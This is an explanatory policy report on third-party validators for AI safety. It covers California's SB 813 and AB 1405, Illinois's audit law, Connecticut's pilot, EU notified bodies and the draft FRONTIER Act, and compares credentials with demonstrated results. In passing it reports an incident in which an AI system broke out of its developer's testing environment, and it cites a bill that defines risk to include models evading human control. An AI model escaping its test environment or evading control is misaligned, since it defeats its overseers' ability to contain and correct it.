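# Third-party validators for AI safety: what they must demonstrate and who should check them

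## What is a third-party validator, and why would a government rely on one?

A third-party validator is an outside organisation that judges whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the company that develops it, meets a safety standard. Outside reviewers have checked banks, airlines and nuclear plants for decades. In AI the practice is new and was almost entirely voluntary until recently, but governments have begun to give validators an official role. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law that creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Connecticut has set up a pilot, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to retain an IVO. Under all of these plans, private organisations do most of the examining,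 and the government decides which organisations may do it.

### Who does the checking, and against what

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relationship to the company. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing an audit system for AI, gives the standard definitions. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products, as when a developer's safety team tries to make a new model misbehave before release. In a second-party audit, the company's contractual partner does the audit or hires someone to do it, typically to check whether the company has kept to the contract. For example, a city that buys a facial recognition system might test it for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent organisation becomes involved specifically to audit the company, usually against a standard set beforehand.

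Writers on auditing disagree about whether an auditor paid by the company it audits is independent enough to count as a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire, and calls hired outsiders "external". *AI auditing* (2024) classes any auditor with a contract with the company as "internal", including the independent auditors that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms. A firm that a developer chooses and pays to certify its model can therefore be a third party, an external auditor or an internal one, depending on the definition. "Validator" covers any outside organisation that does the judging, whoever pays it.

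A validator can also check either whether a company follows its own safety rules or whether those rules are adequate. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of twelve companies that had one by May 2025. Suppose a framework promises to test every new model for help with making biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above 50. A compliance audit establishes whether the developer ran the test and held back the models that scored above 50, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass every year. An adequacy assessment establishes whether the test is hard enough to reveal the danger and whether 50 is a sensible threshold.

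A compliance audit is much easier than an adequacy assessment, because the validator can check the company against a written text. For an adequacy assessment, someone has to set the standard. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University whose work underlies most current proposals, wants governments to set it. Her opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), describes independent verification as a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a laboratory kept its word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable ("frontier") systems, combines both approaches. It includes verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true, and evaluation, which means measuring what the systems and the company's practices are like.

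### Authority runs down, money runs up

A government first decides on an outcome, such as a ceiling on the accident rate of self-driving cars. It then licenses validators. A licence, which some laws call a "designation", officially allows an organisation to act as a validator, and the government can revoke it. The validators examine developers and decide whether to approve them. Finally, an oversight body checks the validators. This body may be the agency that grants the licences or a separate institution.

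Accreditation, which is narrower than a licence, is formal recognition by a specialised body that an organisation is competent to do a defined kind of check. *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (2012) describes existing American programmes in which either the government or an accreditation body it has approved may vouch for the verifiers. Britain's scheme for digital identity services separates the roles, according to *Certification* (2025) by OfDIA, the government office for digital identities. OfDIA sets the rules. UKAS, the national accreditation service, assesses whether the certifying firms are competent, so officials can rely on a specialist for that judgement. Those firms evaluate the identity services, and the services that pass can join a public register.

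Under most current American proposals, the developer picks and pays its own validator, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. This client-pays model makes the validator answerable to both the government, which can withdraw its licence, and the developer, which can take its business elsewhere.

Validators can depend on developers for more than fees. Testing a large model can take a lot of computing power, and the developer is often the obvious supplier. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack of the company Hugging Face, it used $400,000 worth of tokens (the units in which developers sell the use of their models), covered by credits that OpenAI had paid for. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators also currently depend on developers'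 goodwill to see anything beyond what an ordinary user sees, and sometimes for funding.

### From regulatory markets to IVOs

Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators in *Rules for a Flat World*, a 2017 book about law in a global economy. Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), first released a few months after OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 appeared. Hadfield and Clark (2023) set out the proposal more fully in *Regulatory Markets*, starting from two things they think existing AI regulation lacks.

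AI rules in the West lack technical detail. They require systems to be "fair" or "robust" without specifying what that means, whereas Canada's toy rules specify how fast a flame may travel along the fabric of a doll held at 45 degrees. Governments have hoped that industry standards bodies would supply the numbers, but the main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a business to set its own objectives and pursue them. More detailed rules are possible. A Chinese standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, though Hadfield and Clark add that nobody yet knows how this affects the quality or cost of the systems.

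Democratic control is also missing. Hadfield and Clark accept engineers writing standards for steam boilers, because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode. But how much bias to tolerate in a hiring system is a political choice, and a committee of mostly company engineers has no mandate to make it.

Their remedy is for elected governments to set the outcome, as a number or a principle, and for private regulators to devise the methods. In this version, the private regulators may also impose requirements and collect fines. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. The regulators then compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on strictness, because each must show that it achieves the government's outcome or lose its licence.

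Hadfield and Clark use the example of biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their flaws. A panel of experts would grant licences based on whether a company's approval of a model warrants high confidence that even a skilled attacker could not get the model to help non-state groups produce listed toxins. The panel would judge what counts as "high confidence", at first case by case.

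Hadfield and Clark would compel developers to take part, but Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make participation voluntary and offer protection from tort law as an incentive. Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue for damages. Ball worries that without some alternative, judges and juries with no particular expertise will write the first real safety standards for AI, in whatever order the lawsuits arrive. Under "private governance", a developer can opt in to certification by a private body, which audits it once a year. In return it gains a safe harbour from tort suits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless the developer has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

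A government commission would license the private bodies, audit them periodically and revoke the licence of any that behaved negligently. Revocation would strip the safe harbour from every developer that the body had certified. If companies A and B both chose the most lenient body, and B's badly supervised model caused a disaster, A would lose its protection too. Ball hopes that developers who foresee this will avoid lax certifiers, so that the clients themselves become a check on quality. Ball concedes that revocation is a blunt instrument. It also depends on a commission willing to expose careful developers to lawsuits along with the careless one, and I expect commissions to be less willing the more large developers share a certifier.

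Ball's version also gives the elected government a smaller role. The private bodies publish the technical standards. To keep out politics and mission creep, Ball would deny the commission broad power to make rules. Hadfield and Clark, by contrast, had wanted the state to set the outcome because that choice is political.

The nonprofit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation and restored the state's role. In its early drafts, a state's attorney general would license "multi-stakeholder regulatory organizations", which Fathom now calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the scheme described in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, licensed expert organisations compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. The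 developer, the tester and the standard-setter are separate entities. Fathom is funded by philanthropy and takes no corporate donations.

Fathom also made the scheme easier for a legislature to adopt in pieces. Certification can cover a single area of risk, such as children's safety, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported in October 2025, and the legal benefit can be smaller than Ball's full safe harbour. Supporters of the model now disagree about whether it should be voluntary. Hadfield, who counts the people at Fathom as colleagues, thinks opting in is fine for everyday risks such as unreliable business software, but that catastrophic risks are too serious to leave optional.

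### The case for private validators

The argument officials hear most often for relying on validators is about staffing. Frontier systems change quickly and take deep specialist knowledge to examine, and Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep people who have it. The concern is scale, since government testers can do useful work. The same paper credits the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with finding problems before release that developers then fixed.

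Hadfield argues that giving CAISI more money would not be enough, because the tests it would need do not exist yet. Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they cannot say when they have tested enough to call it safe. Someone has to develop that science, and Hadfield expects a paying market to attract investors and engineers whom a public agency would not. This is a forecast about an industry that hardly exists, but the gap it is meant to fill is real. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. They also suggest that an agency that would otherwise have to regulate 1,000 companies might need to oversee only five or ten private regulators. It would still need its own technical staff.

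Fixed rules also go out of date. Ball gives the example of laws that define a frontier model by some characteristic of the model. Developers then began to produce "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to a later stage of training, and many of the legal thresholds would have missed these models although they were plainly at the frontier. A validator responsible for an outcome can change its tests as soon as the technology changes, which a legislature cannot do with its laws. Agreements between countries are slower still. An effort to harmonise the rules for medical devices began in 1992 and, according to Hadfield and Clark, failed after twenty years.

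A government may also rely on a validator because a developer that wants to release a model before its rivals do is poorly placed to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues write that internal safety teams can face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early, and that groupthink can lead people in close-knit teams to keep their doubts to themselves. Homewood and colleagues cite auditing research in which employees told outside reviewers about problems they had not reported to senior management. A validator with several clients can also compare them and recommend to one company a safeguard that works at another.

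The most distinctive argument for validators, and the most speculative, is that several can compete. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's results, and one convenes jury-like panels to decide whether the system treats different groups fairly. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A single agency would probably have chosen one method and kept it. Ball also sees room for specialists, such as a body that deals only with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Having several validators also keeps any one institution from holding all the power to decide what is safe, which Brundage and colleagues count as an advantage over leaving the job to government.

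This system works only if better validators do better in the market. Hadfield and Clark propose that a regulator should lose its licence if it fails to achieve the outcome the government set. That is workable for self-driving cars, because a government can count accidents. But biological attacks that a model might assist can't be counted before they happen, and a year without one is weak evidence that the validator's tests were good. A government therefore needs another way to tell whether a validator is competent, meaning that it would find a serious flaw if there were one.

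The other open question is how to keep a competent validator honest when the developer that chose and pays it would prefer not to hear about a flaw. Hadfield and Clark themselves list collusion between regulators and their clients among the model's risks, along with governments neglecting to fund oversight. Skill and honesty need separate safeguards, because examining a validator's methods will not reveal whether it keeps quiet about flaws it finds, and banning financial ties will not make it any better at finding them.

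## What do laws already passed require of AI validators?

Under the American laws passed in 2026, a validator typically has to describe its methods, show that its staff are qualified and manage its conflicts of interest. None of these laws requires a validator to prove that it can find a dangerous flaw. Connecticut comes closest, because officials there can drop a validator if a model it approved later causes the kind of harm it was checked for. Illinois is the only state that requires developers of frontier models to hire a validator. The requirement starts in 2028 and is for a compliance audit.

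### Becoming an IVO in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives responsibility to the Government Operations Agency, which contains the state's Department of Technology. By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide what applicants have to submit, the criteria for designating an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. The law sets no date for the first designation.

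An applicant must submit evidence of its qualifications, information that addresses the agency's criteria, and whatever documents the agency needs to check the application. It must also set out the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use, so the validator picks its own tests. Validators also picked their own tests in Hadfield and Clark's proposal, but the government first set an outcome, and the validator had to show that its tests achieved it. SB 813 sets no outcome. An applicant that wanted to assess whether models help people make biological weapons could propose both the questions and the pass mark, and the agency would have to judge them without an official statement of how much risk is acceptable.

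The law lists four matters that the agency must consider, at a minimum, when it writes its criteria:

- whether the organisation can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on that company

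The agency has yet to write the rules under these headings, and they could turn out strict or lax. The law defines an IVO as an auditor with "demonstrated expertise", which allows but does not require the agency to demand a practical demonstration, such as finding a flaw that officials have planted in a test model. An agency short of technical staff may well settle for CVs and a description of methods.

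The rule on fees is more definite. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. For example, a developer could pay $500,000 for an assessment but could not promise another $100,000 for a pass. If it failed, it could still hire a different IVO the following year, since the law lets the developer choose. The agency will also have to decide what counts as operational dependence. An evaluator that can only afford to test a model with computing credits from the developer, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation, might or might not count as dependent.

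The agency's procedures for suspending or dropping an IVO must cover failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, inadequate documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list does not include wrongly passing a dangerous model. If an IVO did so after a careful, well-documented but badly designed assessment, the agency would have to argue that the mistake itself cast reasonable doubt on the IVO's competence, and the IVO's lawyers would contest that.

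The agency would also struggle to learn about false passes from IVOs' annual reports. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than twelve months after its designation. It must summarise its standards and methods, and describe any changes to its application, its governance or the funding that bears on its independence. The IVO need not disclose how many systems it examined, how many it approved or what it found, so legislators might be unable to tell an IVO that approves half its clients from one that approves all of them. It may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

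SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO. It also gives an IVO no right to see anything inside a developer, so access depends on the contract between them. Taking part helps a developer a little in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can cite the audit in its defense, but the injured person can still argue that the audit was poor.

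This may add little to existing law. When the legislature debated an earlier version, the Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards or reasonable safety practices. If so, the main reason to seek an IVO's approval would be commercial, such as reassuring a hospital or bank considering buying the system.

### The commission and the liability shield that California dropped

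Many summaries of SB 813 describe provisions that are no longer in the bill. GovBuddy's summary, which the site marks as verified on 15 September 2026, still describes a state commission that designates the IVOs, but the legal text below it includes no commission. The bill changed so much in eighteen months that readers need to check which version an account describes.

The March 2025 version offered developers far more protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would then have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices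 serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

State control over the certifiers was also weak in that draft. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one and could not have modified the plan an applicant submitted. Each applicant would have audited its own independence from the industry. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a few organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

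In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the shield to a "rebuttable presumption", meaning a court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The signed law contains no presumption.

The legislature also dropped a power that would have made validators more accountable. The 2025 text would have let the attorney general revoke an organisation's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm. That test would have been crude, since a good validator can be unlucky, but it depended on results, while the six matters in the final law concern how an IVO behaves.

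The signed law also entirely drops a commission that had been added to the bill later. By July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill would have set up a seven-member commission to write two tiers of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would have covered what state law already required, and an "advanced safety standard", which IVOs would have specialised in applying, would have covered systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. To qualify, an IVO would have had to be able to verify that a system had reached, and would maintain, an appropriate level of risk. The corresponding criterion in the signed law is only that the IVO can assess the risks and identify the metrics it used.

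Business groups disliked the commission. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that the bill left the legal force of the standards unclear. The final law replaces the commission with working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. They advise the agency on identifying standards and on its procedures for IVOs. Working groups are a sensible response to the Chamber's valid point about expertise. But the commission would also have decided how safe an AI system should be, and the signed law doesn't assign that decision to any particular body.

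### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. SB 813 creates a title that auditors may seek, whereas AB 1405 makes registration mandatory for certain audits. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

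A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A team that attacks a model to see whether it will write malware is measuring the model's behaviour, so it probably does not need to register if it draws no conclusion about legal compliance.

To register, an auditor must provide its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in 500 words or fewer, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and describe the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. This last requirement is the closest either California law comes to requiring evidence that an audit works, but it doesn't apply to an auditor that makes no such claims. Registration requires no exam or minimum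 qualification, and the registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. It must report to the client its results and the evidence for them, any appropriate fixes for deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety rules, so far as the audit covers them. The report must also disclose what the auditor could not examine, including gaps in access. Without this disclosure, a validator that saw only half of a company's records could issue a report that looked complete.

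The employment rules cover people who move between auditors and developers. A firm may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody may look for or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. Earlier versions also barred the auditor from taking a job with the client for twelve months after the audit, but the legislature removed that restriction, so an auditor can now sign a favourable report and seek a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends.

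AB 1405 treats accountants differently. Licensed accountants and accountancy firms must still register, but if they follow their profession's own rules, they automatically satisfy the law's requirements on independence and objectivity and can also satisfy its requirements for the audit report. The same exemption covers the rule that an audit team must have the specialised skills for the job. Accountancy codes also require competence, but the California Board of Accountancy, whose expertise is in accountancy, will investigate complaints that an accountancy firm misunderstood a model's safeguards.

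For other auditors, the Government Operations Agency may investigate after it receives a report of a violation, and may obtain the information it reasonably needs. A violation can lead to removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general, but the agency must first give the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. The text does not provide for routine inspections or for repeating part of an audit to check the result.

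An investigation therefore depends on someone complaining, and it isn't obvious who would. A developer that received an easy pass has no reason to object, and outsiders may never see the report, because the law doesn't require the auditor to give it to anyone but the client. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to know about a careless audit, so the whistleblower rules are important. An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting suspected violations to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency's complaints page, and may not retaliate against those who do. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is breaking the law. That could cover an employee who reports that the auditor lied about its independence, but it is less clear that it covers one who merely thinks the firm's tests are too easy.

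### Audits in Illinois, but not in New York

California now regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any AI audits. The Assembly committee's analysis lists several bills that lost an audit requirement in the legislature. One was SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. An earlier draft would have made them hire an outside auditor every year. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, doesn't require third-party audits either, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes.

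The Assembly committee thought the lack of rules for auditors might explain California's record. Four industry groups had written that an AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and that there were no comprehensive standards for the audits or the auditors. On that view, SB 813 and AB 1405 prepare for later mandates. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

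Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audit requirement.

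The Illinois requirements apply to developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. Each developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and secures its models. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, according to the California Assembly committee that studied the Illinois bill, whereas California's IVOs have no such right.

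The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their duties under the law. The report must disclose the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can obtain the full report, and the developer publishes a high-level summary for the public.

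This is a compliance audit with some attention to how the company runs itself. An auditor could object if a framework omits a topic the Act requires, but a developer can comply even if its framework covers the topic badly. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, but in June 2026 it published a more demanding proposal, which the Assembly committee quotes. Under that proposal, an independent evaluator would publish an adequacy assessment, reviewing the developer's latest risk report and stating any disagreement with the developer's estimate of the risk.

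The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors of frontier AI have far fewer such standards to follow than financial auditors do, so in the first years each firm will probably decide for itself how many records to sample and how many employees to interview. The timing makes this harder, because Illinois developers need auditors starting the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, a year before California's registry has to open.

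### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut is starting with a smaller program that requires more precise commitments. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires the Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot with at most five IVOs, in which developers may choose to take part. The section takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031.

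An applicant must list the harms it intends to prevent. For each risk, it must propose a definition of the acceptable level, metrics for judging whether that level produces good outcomes, a target for each metric with supporting data, and a plan for checking whether approved models keep meeting the targets. For example, an applicant that wants to verify that chatbots do not encourage self-harm would need to state the rate of harmful replies it considers acceptable and explain how it will measure that rate, including after release. The applicant must also have procedures for reassessing a model when the developer makes a material change, such as to the training data or the intended use.

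Here too the validator proposes the standard, but it has to put the standard in numbers before the state approves it. Officials can later compare the validator's approvals with its own targets. SB 813 requires an applicant to list metrics but doesn't require targets for them.

The commissioner of consumer protection can suspend or remove an IVO whose verification process is ineffective or misleading, including one that failed to check models against its own metrics and targets. The commissioner can also act if a verified model causes a type of harm the programme covered and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. This is fairer than the rule in California's 2025 draft because it requires a link between the harm and the validator's mistake. The rule will be most useful for harms common enough to show up during the pilot's three and a half years, and less useful for rare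 ones such as biological attacks.

A developer may use its verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only when the harm falls within the scope the state approved for that verification. It may not do so when the attorney general or another state agency brings the case, and it loses this benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. Fathom calls this evidentiary support "a meaningful market incentive". That seems optimistic, since the law makes the verification admissible but does not set how much weight the court must give it.

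Unlike the California laws, the pilot includes an evaluation. The department must evaluate the programme by 31 December 2028 with the help of a policy institute at the University of Connecticut, which develops the criteria and reports to the legislature a month later. The criteria may include how many companies took part and whether the programme met its targets for reducing harm. But the evaluation is due only fifteen months after the section takes effect. In that time the department has to choose its IVOs and the IVOs have to find clients, so there may be little to evaluate beyond the quality of the applications.

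Virginia decided to study the idea first. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission must consider the risks AI poses in the state, the existing standards and ways of measuring whether safeguards work, what other states do, and the cost. It must also assess whether identifiable and measurable metrics exist for determining levels of risk. Connecticut's application form is based on the assumption that such metrics exist, at least for the risks an applicant chooses to cover.

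The commission must examine whether the state could license IVOs, and which agency would do it, only if it recommends a framework. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended, according to its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. But the act leaves the commission free to advise against one.

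### Notified bodies and certifiers in Europe

The European Union has much longer experience with private validators, because its rules for products such as medical devices and lifts already rely on them. A "notified body" is an organisation that a national authority has approved to check whether products meet EU law. Article 31 of the EU AI Act sets out what such a body needs to assess high-risk AI systems. It must have suitable cybersecurity, liability insurance and enough staff with the relevant technical knowledge. It must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors. Neither the body nor the staff doing the assessment may have been directly involved in designing the system, and the body may not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement.

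The EU Act's ban on assessing one's own work resembles California's. The Act also requires validators to carry insurance, which SB 813 and AB 1405 do not. This matters because an insurer that expects to pay for a validator's mistakes has a reason to care how the validator works. But like the American laws, the EU Act lets the company choose its validator.

Notified bodies also have a limited role under the Act. For most uses on its high-risk list, including hiring and credit scoring, the company assesses its own system. The main exception is biometric identification and similar systems, for which the company needs a notified body unless it has fully applied the official technical standards. AI that forms part of a medical device or another regulated product goes through that product's usual checks. The Act as first passed applied the rules for listed uses from August 2026, but in November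 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate provisions. The EU's code of practice for these models dates from July 2025, and developers sign it voluntarily. Signatories whose models pose "systemic" risks agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience testing models. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic because evaluators are scarce, but it also gives developers an incentive not to find any.

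Validators can also be accredited. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that lets each company set its own objectives. An accreditation service such as Britain's UKAS can use ISO/IEC 42006 to judge whether a certifier's auditors understand AI and whether its procedures are sound. But this accreditation shows only that a firm can audit a management system, which is weak evidence that it could tell whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

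### The requirements side by side

In the table, "credentials" include qualifications, descriptions of methods and formal accreditation. "Results" means evidence that a validator's judgements turn out to be correct. New York and Virginia are absent because neither has yet set requirements for validators of frontier models.

| Law or standard | Voluntary or mandatory? | Who sets the safety standard? | Who chooses and pays the validator? | What does approval earn? | Credentials or results? |
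|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Validator proposes methods; agency and working groups identify standards | Developer may choose and pay, at market rates | An audit is relevant in court, but not conclusive | Credentials, unless the agency's criteria add a practical test |
| California AB 1405 | Registration mandatory for compliance auditors from 2029; no duty to be audited | State law, and industry standards where they exist | Client may choose and pay | Nothing specified | Credentials |
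| Connecticut pilot | Voluntary | Validator proposes; department approves | Developer chooses; the law does not settle who pays | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Credentials to enter; poor results can lead to removal |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mandatory for large frontier developers from 2028 | The Act, together with the developer's own framework | Developer hires the auditor | Fulfils a legal duty | Neither; the auditor must follow accepted auditing standards |
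| EU notified bodies | Mandatory for some high-risk systems | EU law and official technical standards | Company chooses and pays | Permission to sell the system in the EU, once other duties are met | Credentials |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary to sign; outside evaluation then expected, with exceptions | The code, with risk thresholds that the developer defines | Developer | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act | Credentials and experience |
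| ISO/IEC 42006 | Voluntary | International standards body; the audited company sets its own objectives | Company chooses and pays its certifier | A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 | Credentials |

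## What would the FRONTIER Act require of a validator?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a validator would have to convince a federal official that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods can keep the catastrophic risks of the models it assesses at an acceptable level. The bill sets out the most detailed standard for AI validators that anyone has drafted. But applicants would make their case in a written plan, and they wouldn't have to find a flaw in a real model before getting a licence.

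Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two co-sponsors from each party. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed to an incident that week in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. Congress has not passed the bill. By early December, Trahan had produced a revised version without Obernolte's name on it, but most supporters and critics have discussed the July text.

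### Audits for large developers, assessments for very large ones

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Which outside checks the developer needs depends on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years, including those of its affiliates.

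| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | None, but it must report on new models and serious incidents |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Compliance audit every year |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Compliance audit every year, and an adequacy assessment at least every six months |

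The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. A large developer publishes a safety framework, which must meet minimum requirements set by regulation, and hires a third party to report whether it has substantially complied. The auditor doesn't need a federal licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems, but it can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

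Only a licensed IVO may do the adequacy assessment. The IVO judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for the risks of unreleased models that the developer uses internally. It could therefore object to a weak framework even if the developer had followed it faithfully.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but has found a gap in the thresholds. A developer needs an IVO only if it exceeds both the revenue figure and the spending figure, so a research company with little revenue could spend well over $10 billion without needing one. If its revenue were below $50 million, it would also escape the compliance audit. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. A developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing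 power might not count as a frontier developer.

### Getting a licence

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill establishes this official in a single line of its definitions, even though the whole scheme depends on the official. The bill also gives the office no budget.

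An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it will use to assess a developer
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check whether the developer has taken it
- how it will keep its methods up to date as models and companies change
- any subcontractors it intends to use
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and of its subcontractors.

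As in California, an applicant chooses its own tests. But it must cover all the catastrophic risks in the bill, whereas an applicant in Connecticut can choose which harms to cover. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Few organisations have experts in all of these areas. A firm of biologists could apply if it hired a cybersecurity company as a subcontractor, but it would remain responsible for the whole assessment. The subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts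 of interest.

To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. This standard is much stricter than California's, where the agency need only consider whether an applicant can assess risks and identify its metrics. It may be too strict to apply literally, since an IVO can recommend safeguards but can't install them. How strict it is in practice depends on what evidence the Under Secretary demands. The regulations could require applicants to demonstrate their methods on a test model, or they could accept a well-written plan and strong CVs. The regulations must also provide for panels of experts on particular risks to advise on licences, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed for biological weapons. These panels might spot weaknesses in a well-written plan.

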